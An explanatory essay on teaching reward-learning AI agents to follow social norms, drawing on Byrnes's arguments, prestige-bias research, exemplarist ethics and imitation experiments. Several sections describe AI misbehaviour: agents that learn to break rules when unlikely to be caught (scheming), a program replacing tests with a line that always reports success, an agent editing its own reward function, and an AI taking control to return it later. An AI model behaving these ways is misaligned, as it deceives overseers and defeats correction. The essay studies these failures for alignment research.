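# Norm-following and the imitation of admired people in reward-learning AI agents

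## Why reward alone does not teach an agent to respect norms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a reward, a number that rates how things are going. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely. In the 2010s, such agents learned to play Atari games and Go at a superhuman level. Psychologists had already used the term for the way animals learn from reward and punishment, and some neuroscientists think the human brain works similarly, though they disagree about how closely.

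People may learn from reward too, yet they pick up the rules of their society and model themselves on those they admire. They queue, keep promises and return lost wallets, sometimes when nobody would find out if they didn't. An artificial agent learns whatever earns reward, which need not include respecting other people's rules. The open problem is what designers would have to build into an agent for it to behave as these people do, even when it could get away with breaking the rules.

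### How reward shapes an agent

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. The numbers come from the reward function, a piece of code (or a second trained network) that gives each moment a score. In CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use for tests, reaching a coin scores 10 and everything else scores 0. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

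G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a coin worth 10 that the agent reaches on its third step adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

Most of the time the agent receives no reward, so it needs another way to judge whether things are going well. It uses a value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Training improves this estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one. Suppose the agent goes from situation s to situation s′ and collects reward r on the way. Training then moves the old estimate, V(s), a little towards a better-informed one, r + γV(s′). An actor-critic agent learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic).

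Some actor-critic agents also learn a model of their environment, which predicts what would follow from an action. Such an agent can generate several plans, score each one with the value function and carry out the highest-scoring one. The reward function plays no part in choosing the plan, because it scores events only after they happen, and those scores change the value function for later choices. Saying that such an agent "wants" something can simply mean that its value function gives high scores to plans for getting it.

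Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out complex projects and invent technologies, will be a reward-learning design that nobody has invented yet, which he calls brain-like AGI. Many AI researchers expect large language models to reach AGI without it. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) points out that a few lines of code can determine what a program learns to do. A board-game program that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing becomes better and better at winning, but if the signs are swapped, it becomes better and better at losing. Yet by his estimate, a 300-page textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, and wants researchers to treat the choice of reward function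 as its own field.

### What a social norm is

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of each other and whose breach they disapprove of. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) made this definition more precise by specifying the beliefs that sustain a norm. Splitting a cake equally, for example, is a social norm in a group if enough members know that the rule exists and applies to cakes, and prefer to follow it when two conditions hold. Each must believe that enough of the others split cakes equally, and that enough of them expect her to do so. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

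Those two beliefs are enough for some people to conform, because they accept the others' expectation as legitimate. Others conform only if they also think they may face a sanction, an unpleasant act that shows disapproval. Bicchieri also counts rewards for compliance as sanctions. Without these beliefs, people no longer prefer to conform. Brushing one's teeth is not a norm in this sense, because people do it regardless of what others do.

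Following norms of this sort means giving up some payoff. Bicchieri's illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. Someone who cares only about their own payoff always defects. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and expects the other player to follow it too, prefers getting 3 by cooperating to getting 4 by defecting.

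A norm can also shape behaviour without being visible in it. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers in a study that Bicchieri cites, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and oblige them to return the favour. An observer would have seen nobody return a favour, though the duty to do so explained why the Ik worked at night.

### One penalty for the breach and for getting caught

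Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that penalizing an agent for breaking a norm teaches it to avoid getting caught rather than to respect the norm. The penalty applies only to breaches that the reward function, or the person supplying its input, detects. A penalty for lying therefore always produces the same rewards as a penalty for getting caught lying, and the agent learns from those rewards.

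Reward alone favors breaking a norm whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. Suppose a breach gains the agent 1, detection brings a penalty of 10, and the chance of detection is p. The breach is then worth 1 − 10p on average, which is −4 at p = 0.5 and +0.9 at p = 0.01. An agent that can't tell these two situations apart, and meets them equally often, would average −1.55 per breach, so it does best to obey in both. An agent that can tell them apart obeys in the first and breaks the rule in the second. Sharper perception, which designers normally want, therefore makes compliance worse. A penalty above 100 would deter breaches at p = 0.01, but p = 0.001 requires a penalty above 1,000, and no penalty is large enough when there is no chance of detection.

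Praise has the same problem. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. Byrnes predicts that the robot would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

Both the penalty and the button are what Byrnes calls "behaviorist" rewards, or more plainly behaviour-only rewards, because they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. He notes that nearly every reward function in the research literature is of this kind, including those that train chatbots, where a second network scores the answer. The alternative is a thought-dependent reward, which depends partly on what the agent is thinking. One textbook example is the curiosity bonus for meeting something new, since what counts as new depends on what the agent already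 knows. Byrnes thinks human drives related to morality and self-image also depend on thoughts. He doesn't claim that thought-dependence is enough by itself, and he thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to control.

One reply to the detection argument is that traps might teach an agent to dislike sneaking itself, if it is caught and punished when it believes nobody is watching. Byrnes answers with the example of a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead, he will still walk out, because the punishments taught him only which escapes fail. The comparison assumes that the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, so it applies to an agent only where breaking the norm gets it something it already values. The 1 in the sum above stands for that gain, which is above zero for most norms worth having.

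Another reply is that learning systems may favour simpler lessons, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes points out that game-playing agents can learn exceptions, such as that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue. A preference for simplicity might determine which rule an agent learns if it had no evidence either way, but an agent that has got away with a few breaches has evidence for the exception. A commenter on the essay objected that supervisors needn't be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. That seems right about what the agent will do, but Byrnes's claim is about what it would do if it were sure of not being found out.

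An agent earns more reward by obeying norms only when it is observed, but a given agent may not discover this, and it is less certain how often training produces one that does. Byrnes admits that his argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible policy. He also aims it mainly at brain-like AGI, and extends it to language models only if their competence comes to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning rather than on the text they first learn from. An essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research sets out rival predictions: that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward "chisels" a patchwork of context-dependent habits into them, or that they will end up with almost arbitrary long-term goals. All of these predictions fit the same training record, because an AI with any of those motives could score well.

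### A wrong reward, or the wrong lesson from a right one

A reward function whose penalty misses hidden breaches of a norm rewards conduct the programmers didn't want, a fault researchers call reward misspecification. In a more obvious case, a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests replaces those tests with a line that always reports success.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then placed the coin randomly, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right had earned as much reward as getting the coin on every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation,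 in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but doesn't pursue the intended goal. Greater skill doesn't necessarily help, because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, if a planning agent scores plans wrongly, a better model of the world makes it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This remedy worked because the reward function detected the coin wherever it lay. Adding situations in which nobody is watching does not teach the agent a norm if the reward function can't detect the breach either; it only gives the agent more practice at p = 0.01.

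A gap between the value function and the reward function isn't always bad. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would score the drug as good, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and they act on the value function. Some go further and take medicines such as naltrexone, which in effect edit the reward function to match the value function. People applaud this in each other. But a programmer whose agent edited its own reward function would have lost the main means of correcting it, and the correction that normally follows an action would come too late. Byrnes adds that this way of dividing up failures assumes that only behaviour is rewarded, and is less useful when thoughts are rewarded too.

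### Wanting a result and wanting to act in a certain way

Byrnes distinguishes desires about how the world ends up from desires about what happens along the way. He uses the example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and repeats this all evening. The customer is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he is indifferent to the pizza and just enjoys making the waiter run.

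Many norms concern how an agent reaches an outcome. A person who wants there to be as few lies as possible has a reason to tell one lie that prevents five, but a person who wants to be honest doesn't. Byrnes's example is an AI that should leave humans in control. If its aim is only that humans end up in control, it could take control now and hand it back later.

This bears on the detection problem because avoiding sanctions is a result, and an agent can achieve it by concealing what it does. A desire to act honestly would instead give the agent a reason to avoid concealment. Byrnes doesn't expect powerful agents to manage without desires about distant results, so an agent would need both kinds of desire, and its desire to act honestly would have to be strong enough to compete with the others.

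### Why look at people

Evidence from people suggests that an agent can follow a norm even when breaking it would earn more. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had online participants move a circle across a screen to a finishing line, with a starting sum of 20 units that shrank by one every second. The instructions told them to wait at a red light until it turned green, but also explained that anyone could jump the light and that the fastest would earn most. Participants were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light hurt nobody. Following the rule meant giving up 48% of possible earnings, yet 70% waited. In a version with questions beforehand to make sure that people understood what waiting would cost, 58% waited.

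The team also tested how the chance of a penalty affects whether people follow a rule. In this experiment, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity, and 61% of participants waited without any threat of punishment. With a 10% chance of losing all their earnings, at which breaking the rule still paid on average, 62% waited. With a 90% chance, 78% did. Fear of the penalty clearly raised compliance, but most of the compliance was there without it. Some of it depended on the expectations in Bicchieri's definition. When participants considered a case in which no more than a fifth of others disapproved of jumping the light, 35% chose to wait, compared with 56% when more than four-fifths disapproved. Many people still jumped the light, and because the sums were small and the rule was pointless, the experiment is a poor guide to how people respond to serious temptation.

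Researchers have not settled what in the brain produces such behaviour. Byrnes proposes Approval Reward, his name for reward that arises when people we care about seem to feel good or bad about us. He says the same drive also produces status-seeking, credit-taking and blame-avoidance, which is one reason not to copy human motivation wholesale. Another is that humans sometimes launch coups. An AI would also not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society, so even a faithful copy of the drives might turn out differently. An essay on his theory in the magazine Asterisk describes the aim as borrowing the brain's methods of teaching itself, in the hope of producing prosocial motives instead of selfish ones. It warns that the theory is far from validated in its details and might not carry over to a superintelligence.

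A designer who wants only the useful part has to decide whom the agent should copy, since any group includes bullies and cheats. The agent then needs a motive to copy them, because seeing somebody return a wallet only gives it information. It also has to work out which norms hold, and what people visibly do can be a poor guide, as with the Ik. Finally, something other than fear of detection has to keep the agent following those norms when the probability of detection, p, is 0.01.

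## How people choose whom to admire and copy

A child growing up among hunters has to learn from the people around her, and some are much more worth learning from than others. At first she can't tell a good hunter from a lucky one. The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) proposed in *The Evolution of Prestige* that humans deal with this problem partly by watching whom other people look up to. On their theory, prestige, the standing that others grant freely out of admiration, exists because people learn from each other.

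### Deference as the price of a lesson

According to the theory, natural selection favoured learners who could compare the people around them and copy the most successful. Learners can pick up little from a glimpse at a distance. A hunter's success may depend on how he makes his bows and tracks animals, and even on how he eats and sleeps, so learners need to spend time near him. To win his company, they defer to him by showing him respect, offering help he hasn't asked for and excusing him from some of his obligations.

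Because this deference is visible, a newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can still see whom the others gather round and copy that person. Researchers call the tendency to copy such people prestige bias. Because nobody knows exactly which of the hunter's habits help him catch game, the theory predicts that learners will copy many of them, including his use of a magic charm, and will listen to him on subjects where he has no special knowledge.

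The claim that people get lessons from a hunter by deferring to him looks weak. In their review of the evidence, *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) point out that if many people defer to the same hunter, each gets little of his time, so deference may get them very few lessons.

People also defer out of fear. A dominant person gets his way by threatening harm, and others submit to avoid it. Henrich and Gil-White regard dominance as the older route to high rank, shared with other primates, and prestige as probably unique to humans, though some later studies report signs of it in other animals. *Social Status*, an essay on the website Melting Asphalt, describes how people avoid dominant individuals but seek out prestigious ones. An observer could use this difference to tell the two apart. An agent that only counted favours and respectful gestures might take a gang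 leader for a role model. It would do better to notice whom people approach when they are free to stay away.

### What the experiments found

*Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) tested prestige bias in three- and four-year-olds. In the first study, 23 children saw a film of two adults playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of them for ten seconds. In other clips, without the bystanders, the adults made opposite choices. For example, one happily drank blue water and made a disgusted face at yellow, while the other did the reverse. Then the children chose for themselves. Their odds of copying an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58). The bystanders' attention had no detectable effect on which adult's name for a new object the children used.

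The team tested another 48 children to see whether prestige carries over from one field to another. The bystanders now watched one woman either while she used objects or while she ate and drank. Children copied her about 69% of the time when the test involved the same kind of activity, but about 52% of the time, no better than chance, when it involved the other kind. This goes against the prediction that prestigious people have influence outside their field, at least for small children. Few of the children knew what they were responding to. Only 22 said which woman they thought the bystanders had watched, and 12 of those were right.

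Adults seem to copy what others pay attention to even when they have better information. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi in which participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. Participants could see how long other players had spent looking at each of four designs, and they were more likely to copy the designs with longer viewing times. In the third season they could also see how well each design had scored. They relied on scores and viewing times about equally, although they should have ignored viewing times, which were unrelated to success in this game. The first two seasons may simply have got them used to using viewing times.

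Prestige bias helps learners only if prestigious people really are more skilled, and the evidence that they are is patchy. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation for hunting did better on tests of aim, strength at drawing a bow and knowledge of animal calls, but not on tests of eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one team found no link between how often neighbours named a man as important for his personal qualities and how much he knew about medicinal plants. But 72% of all nominations went to men with formal positions, so the question may have measured power instead of prestige. Another team found that good Tsimane hunters earned respect. But they had no extra influence in village meetings, where schooling and fluent Spanish mattered more, so people may go on respecting a skill after it has stopped being useful.

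Jiménez and Mesoudi add that several studies measured only how skilled people seemed to their neighbours. These studies can't show whether prestigious people are actually more skilled, because people earn prestige by seeming skilled. More than 1,000 ethnographic texts from 60 cultures link prestige with knowledge but contain little evidence that people preferentially copy the prestigious. This may be because earlier anthropologists weren't interested in who copied whom.

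### Admiration as a feeling attached to a person

These experiments show whom people copy, but a designer also needs to know how the mind chooses. In *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, Heyes (2017) argues that research on selective copying should separate these two questions more clearly, since explaining what a habit is good for doesn't explain what produces it.

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes suggests that the brain attaches a valence, roughly a score for how good or bad something is, to every concept a person has, including other people. On this theory, liking or admiring Tom Hanks means that the thought of him has a positive valence. Byrnes calls the feeling "liking / admiring" because no existing word seemed quite right. In his introduction to the series, he connects it with deference, mirroring and social status, and distinguishes it from an innate drive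 to feel liked or admired.

The score can come from innate drives, or it can spread between thoughts that occur within a fraction of a second of each other. If Alice punches Beth, then whenever Beth remembers it, the thought of Alice leads straight to the thought of the punch, and Beth's score for Alice falls. If Beth already thinks skateboarding is cool and sees that Alice is good at it, her score for Alice rises.

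If this is right, admiration depends on what the admirer already values. Someone who thinks cruelty is cool will admire an accomplished bully, and an agent whose value function gives high scores to undetected lying may come to admire skilled liars. The theory doesn't obviously explain the results of Chudek's experiments with children, in which ten seconds of attention changed whom the children copied but not whom they wanted to play with. Either copying can occur without liking, or asking a three-year-old to pick a playmate is too crude a measure of liking.

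### Cues for an artificial learner

An artificial learner could choose people by their observed success, by the attention others pay them, by their similarity to itself, or by its own evaluation of them. Success and attention can favour different people. Suppose Ana lands a fish on 60% of days and Ben on 40%, and a newcomer watches both for one day. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that Ben catches something and Ana doesn't, and a newcomer who went by success alone would then copy Ben. Eight of the ten villagers, who have fished beside both for years, gather round Ana, the better fisher. If the newcomer could watch for fifty days, she would see Ana succeed more often than Ben about 98% of the time. She would then hardly need the villagers, who could mislead her if they still gathered round a man who had been the best fisher twenty years ago.

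The attention a person gets from others is therefore most useful as a guide to whom to copy when results are noisy and watching people takes a lot of effort. An AI that could read records of thousands of fishing days would have less use for it than a villager does. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, attention is also harder to fake than confidence, fine clothes or a job title. This is true in a village but not online, where anyone can buy followers.

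Copying successful people poses a more serious problem for an agent that should learn norms, because some people succeed by breaking them. A stallholder who passes off old goods as new and never gets caught earns more than an honest rival. An agent that copies high earners will learn to cheat, just as an agent trained by reward does when the chance of detection is 0.01. Copying the people whom neighbours pay attention to might work better, but only if the neighbours have noticed the fraud and care about it.

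People also prefer to learn from those who resemble them, for instance in dialect. This makes sense when the best action depends on the learner's body and circumstances. But an AI would resemble other AIs more closely than it resembles any human, so a preference for similarity might lead it to stop learning from people altogether.

If the agent evaluated people itself, it could give weight to honesty even where honesty isn't rewarded. But it seems the agent would then need a standard of good conduct before it had learned from anyone.

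### Good people as people like that

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski denies that learners need such a standard first. *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) compares goodness to gold. For thousands of years people used the word "gold" successfully without knowing what distinguishes gold from other elements, because they meant the same stuff as the samples they pointed to. Scientists discovered its atomic structure later. Similarly, she argues, good people are people like those we point to, such as Confucius, Jesus or Francis of Assisi. We identify these people, whom she calls exemplars, by admiring them, and we feel an urge to imitate the people we admire. We can then learn what makes them good through stories and empirical research.

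She defines other moral terms by pointing to the same people. A virtue is a trait we admire in them. A right act is the one they would think the balance of reasons favours, and a duty is an act they would feel guilty for not doing. A good state of affairs is one they aim at.

Zagzebski trusts admiration only if it survives reflection and criticism from others, and she allows that even then it may be mistaken. A whole community could be so wrong about whom to admire that its concept of goodness would be wrong too. Birondo (2017), reviewing Zagzebski's later book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, notes that it gives contempt a central role alongside admiration, so a learner can also find out whom not to imitate.

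It isn't clear how far an exemplar's authority extends. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, asks why Mother Teresa's charity should make her an authority on the death penalty or on what we owe to animals. In Chudek's second study, children who had seen bystanders watch a woman do one activity followed her only in that activity.

### A version for machines

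Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, translated part of Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. Their definition of admiration comes from a standard psychological model of emotions. With the time stamps simplified, it is:

admires(a, b, α) ⟺ a is pleased, and a believes that b is someone else, that b did α, and that ν(α) > 0

Here a is the learner, b is the other agent, α is the action and ν is the action's utility, meaning how much good it does overall. To calculate ν, the agent adds the value of the conditions the action started and subtracts the value of those it ended, for every later moment up to some horizon. Suppose mending a roof makes a house dry, which is worth 2 a day, and ends a draught worth −1 a day. Over ten days, its utility is (2 − (−1)) × 10 = 30.

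Once the learner has admired someone n times, it treats that person as an exemplar and studies their traits. A trait pairs a type of situation with a type of action. If the exemplar is truthful when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the learner replaces the names with a variable to get the rule "when talking with anyone, be truthful", which it then adopts as its own. This way of generalizing, called anti-unification, can work from a couple of examples, which is why the team preferred it to deep learning.

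The team tested this in one small simulation, using a theorem-proving program called ShadowProver. A seller with one new item and one old item described both accurately while another agent watched. From this, the program derived a form of honesty for the observer, and the observer then answered truthfully about a different item. The computation took 3.6 seconds.

However, the observer's view of the seller as an exemplar was already part of the input, so the simulation tested how an agent could learn a trait, not how it could choose whom to learn from. The observer also learned a narrower rule than honesty as people usually understand it. It was to state what it believed if doing so had positive utility, so the rule didn't require it to tell an unwelcome truth.

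The definition of admiration also reverses Zagzebski's order. Her learners admire people first and then work out what goodness is, whereas this agent must be able to tell which actions do good before it can admire anyone. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the source of the utilities among their open questions, along with how to handle uncertainty. An earlier version of the definition, in the same team's *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), added up the utilities of everyone affected and ruled out admiration for any action with a bad effect. That excludes a thief who gives his loot to charity, but also a surgeon whose life-saving operation leaves the patient in pain. Under the later definition, an agent would admire both if the good outweighed the bad.

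### Admired people who are bad

Many people admired Hitler, but Zagzebski argues, according to Stueber, that such admiration doesn't survive reflection. She says we should doubt our admiration when people we trust don't share it, and that it tends to fade when we learn that the person we admire acted mainly from selfish motives. Stueber objects that people trust their own group most, so the rest of the world's horror need not make a Nazi doubt his admiration for Hitler.

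Kant had objected more generally that we must judge an example by moral principles before we can know it is fit to follow. Zagzebski thinks we make no such prior judgement, because we see someone as admirable only by feeling admiration for them. She may be right about the psychology, but admiration presumably feels the same to a Nazi as to anyone else, so the feeling alone can't show that someone is fit to follow.

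The formal version is more vulnerable to this objection. It counts a person as virtuous if at least n agents regard them as an exemplar, so a dictator with n sincere followers qualifies. Raising n doesn't help, because it only excludes less famous people.

A designer could require approval from people outside the admirer's group, including those whom the admired person has harmed. This might well exclude dictators, but the designer would still have to decide whose opinion counts. Stueber's own view suggests another safeguard. He thinks morality begins with ordinary people holding each other to account and seeing things from each other's point of view, and that admiration for exceptional people comes later. Three-year-olds know that hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but children only later understand that people can do more than duty requires. An agent could first learn ordinary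 people's minimum standards, then use them to screen its role models.

### Fame that feeds on itself

If people choose whom to follow by how much attention each person already gets, luck can make someone famous. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good fishers with one follower each, and every newcomer picks one of them with a probability equal to that person's current share of the followers. In the long run, every possible split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one of them ends up with at least 80% of the followers.

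Newcomers who judge for themselves can correct this. Suppose again that Ana is the better fisher, and that newcomers who compare a single day's catch, tossing a coin if it is a tie, choose her 60% of the time. Even a few such newcomers will eventually pull the split to 60:40. But if all the others join the larger group, they may fail to correct it. If one newcomer in five judges independently, Ben could get well ahead by luck and then keep 88% of the followers, because Ana would gain only 60% of that independent fifth.

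An artificial learner would do better to discount attention that people pay to someone only because others already do, since it adds no independent judgement. Many copies of the same AI applying one rule to the same data wouldn't add independent judgements either.

### Irrelevant habits

Children sometimes copy pointless actions. In an experiment by McGuigan that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, five-year-olds watched adults who took needless steps, such as removing a bolt, to get a sticker out of a transparent box. The children copied more of these steps from their head teacher than from a researcher or a stranger. But Chudek, Baron and Birch found that children between two and seven copied needless steps as readily from an adult whom bystanders had ignored as from one whom bystanders had watched. The head teacher's authority, or the children's familiarity with her, may explain the difference.

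Henrich and Gil-White argue that copying many of an admired person's habits makes sense when nobody can tell which ones matter, since wearing a useless charm has little downside. It makes less sense when a habit is harmful. Jiménez and Mesoudi mention an experiment in which anti-vaccination messages had an especially strong effect on people's decisions when the messages came from doctors.

The formal agent treats anything an exemplar does in enough situations as a trait to learn, whether or not it admired that behavior. If the honest seller always wears a hat, the agent learns to wear a hat. Govindarajulu and colleagues define a virtue as a trait that at least n virtuous agents share. An agent that adopted only virtues would ignore one seller's hat but still copy a hat that every seller wore.

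If it also dropped every habit that made no difference to whether customers got what they paid for, it would drop many social norms too. For example, if everyone in the market expects sellers to wear hats and disapproves of those who don't, wearing a hat is a norm, even though it doesn't affect what customers get.

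## How an agent can be made to copy others

A child who sees an admired neighbour hand in a lost wallet learns that people sometimes do this, but she may still keep the next wallet she finds. To follow his example, she must be able to do what he did and also want to. Researchers disagree about where this motivation comes from and whether copying requires it.

### Whether people copy because they want to

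Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to, often without noticing it, and that these desires ultimately come from reward. Sometimes another person shows them how to get something they already want. Someone who wants an apple and sees a friend take one from a cabinet will look in the same cabinet. Imitation can also start with a new desire, as when a child who admires the cool kids at school starts to think skateboarding is a good idea just because they do it. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which he thinks can create a desire as directly as hunger does.

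Other researchers think copying is automatic. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues had children watch someone attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the attacker. The children later attacked the doll more than children who had watched nobody. One theory is that a dedicated brain mechanism makes people copy the movements they see. Supporters of this theory often link the mechanism to mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same.

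Bandura's experiment shows that children copy acts that earned the other person nothing. It can't rule out that the children got something from copying, since they may have enjoyed hitting a doll or imitating someone.

*Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment that is harder to explain by automatic copying. Children aged three to five did a task in which each correct response earned them a plastic disc, but the discs made no difference to how well they did. They then saw other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to get them. When they next worked for discs, they did better. Since they had seen no movements to copy, they had apparently picked up the other children's interest in the discs.

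People are also choosy about copying. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* notes that children copy new acts even when nobody is trying to teach them, but that what, whom and when they copy can all be changed. This fits Byrnes's view, though copying could also be an automatic tendency that something holds back in some situations.

Ordinary training by reward doesn't fully explain copying either. A pigeon that pecks when other pigeons peck will often find food, and may learn to peck whenever they do. But *Social learning through associative processes* points out that the pigeon would have to learn to copy each act separately, and would copy it only when other pigeons were there to prompt it. A child, by contrast, can copy a gesture she has never seen before and repeat it alone the next day.

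This general ability needs explaining, because seeing another person move an arm is unlike feeling one's own arm move. Heyes thinks people learn to imitate from their culture, as they learn to read, and calls imitation a "cognitive gadget".

She and Byrnes may disagree less than it seems, because being able to copy someone doesn't mean wanting to. A child could learn to translate other people's movements into her own without any reward, just as she learns to predict where a ball will land, and then use this skill only when she wants to. Language models already copy people by predicting their text. For norms, though, the motive matters more than the skill. People could lie whenever they speak, but they mostly choose not to. Byrnes remarks that there is no society where people are honest simply because lying has never occurred to them.

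His view would be untestable if he could explain any act of copying by a reward that nobody can observe. Researchers can test it better when they can work out how a demonstration changes the learner's values, or when they can record reward signals in the brain.

### Another person's choice as a reward

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three accounts of what happens when a learner watches someone choose. Their participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which could win or lose them a point. In all three accounts the learner keeps an estimate Q of what each symbol is worth. After choosing symbol c and receiving r, which is +1 or −1, she updates it:

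Q(c) ← Q(c) + α[r − Q(c)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. She then usually picks the symbol with the higher value. Leaving aside a tendency to repeat or switch choices, her probability of picking A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

where a larger β means that her choices follow her values more strictly. The accounts differ in what happens when she sees a demonstrator choose symbol d. In the equations below, k is the strength of imitation.

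Under *decision biasing*, the demonstration makes her more likely to choose d next time but leaves her values alone:

P(d) ← P(d) + k[1 − P(d)]

Under *model-based imitation*, she builds up a separate estimate, Q_D, of what the demonstrator values, and lets it influence her choices:

Q_D(d) ← Q_D(d) + k′[1 − Q_D(d)]

Under *value shaping*, the demonstration changes her own values:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + k[1 − Q(d)]

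This has the same form as the update after winning a point, with 1 in place of r. The learner treats the demonstrator's choice as if it were her own win, which is why Najar and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward.

Suppose both symbols start at 0, β is 2 and k is 0.3, and the learner sees the demonstrator choose A once. With decision biasing, her chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 65% for one choice, then returns to 50% unless her own winnings have changed her values. With value shaping, Q(A) rises to 0.3, which also gives a 65% chance of choosing A, but the chance stays at 65% until her own results change it. A second demonstration would raise Q(A) to 0.51 and the chance to 73%.

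Model-based imitation can also last, because she remembers what the demonstrator seemed to like, but her own values are still 0. If she found out that somebody had paid the demonstrator to choose A, she could ignore Q_D and go back to choosing A 50% of the time. A learner whose values have been shaped can't do this so easily, because a value of 0.3 looks the same whether it came from watching or from winning.

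Najar's team showed participants choices made by a computer, but told them that another participant was making them. Participants could not see whether those choices won. A skilled demonstrator chose the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%. The first experiment had 24 participants, who saw both kinds of demonstrator, and the second had 44, who saw only one kind. Participants sometimes watched or made several choices in a row, so the researchers could see whether the influence of demonstrations accumulated and how long it lasted.

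When the demonstrator was skilled, value shaping best described an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all of them in the second. Decision biasing predicted that a demonstration would influence the next choice more than the one after it, but people's choices didn't show this drop. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model that ignored demonstrations usually fitted best. In data from a third experiment, in which 302 people watched the recorded choices of real participants, value shaping was again the best model for the largest share of people, but only an estimated 53%.

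Participants gave more weight to their own results than to the demonstrator's choices, even though a skilled demonstrator chose better than they did. They may have trusted their own experience more, or considered that the demonstrator's choice might have lost.

Participants had to judge a demonstrator's skill without seeing the results of his choices. Najar and colleagues suggest that people imitate a demonstrator more after he picks the symbol they already prefer, and less after he picks the other. If the strength of imitation, k, starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each agreement, two agreements raise it to 0.2 and then 0.36. A disagreement then moves it a fifth of the way back to 0, to about 0.29. Adding this rule improved the model's fit in both of the team's own experiments.

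This rule has a weakness for learning norms, because an agent that already thought cheating was a good idea would come to trust cheats. In the third experiment, half the people also saw the demonstrator's score on an intelligence test, and only they imitated the better demonstrator significantly more.

The experiment doesn't show whether a demonstration adds a bonus to the reward for a choice, raises the choice's value or makes the choice more likely, because all three have the same effect on behaviour when each choice stands alone. A task with several steps could distinguish them. Participants also had to enter the demonstrator's choice before they could go on, so some of the lasting effect might come from making the choice rather than watching it. Since copying a skilled player helped participants win points, the results don't show that people would copy someone when they gained nothing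 by it.

### How songbirds learn a tutor's song

Young songbirds learn to copy songs without external reward. A young male zebra finch, for example, memorises the courtship song of an adult male, his tutor, and later practises on his own until he can reproduce it. He therefore needs some way of judging his own attempts. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this as building an internal reward function that represents what a good performance sounds like.

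Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, looked for such a signal in dopamine-releasing neurons, which in mammals indicate whether a reward was better or worse than expected. The team recorded from these neurons while zebra finches sang, and distorted parts of what the birds heard themselves sing. As Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) summarise the results, the neurons became less active after distorted syllables and more active after undistorted ones. Of the 14 neurons the team confirmed were sending signals to a brain area used for song learning, 13 showed this pattern.

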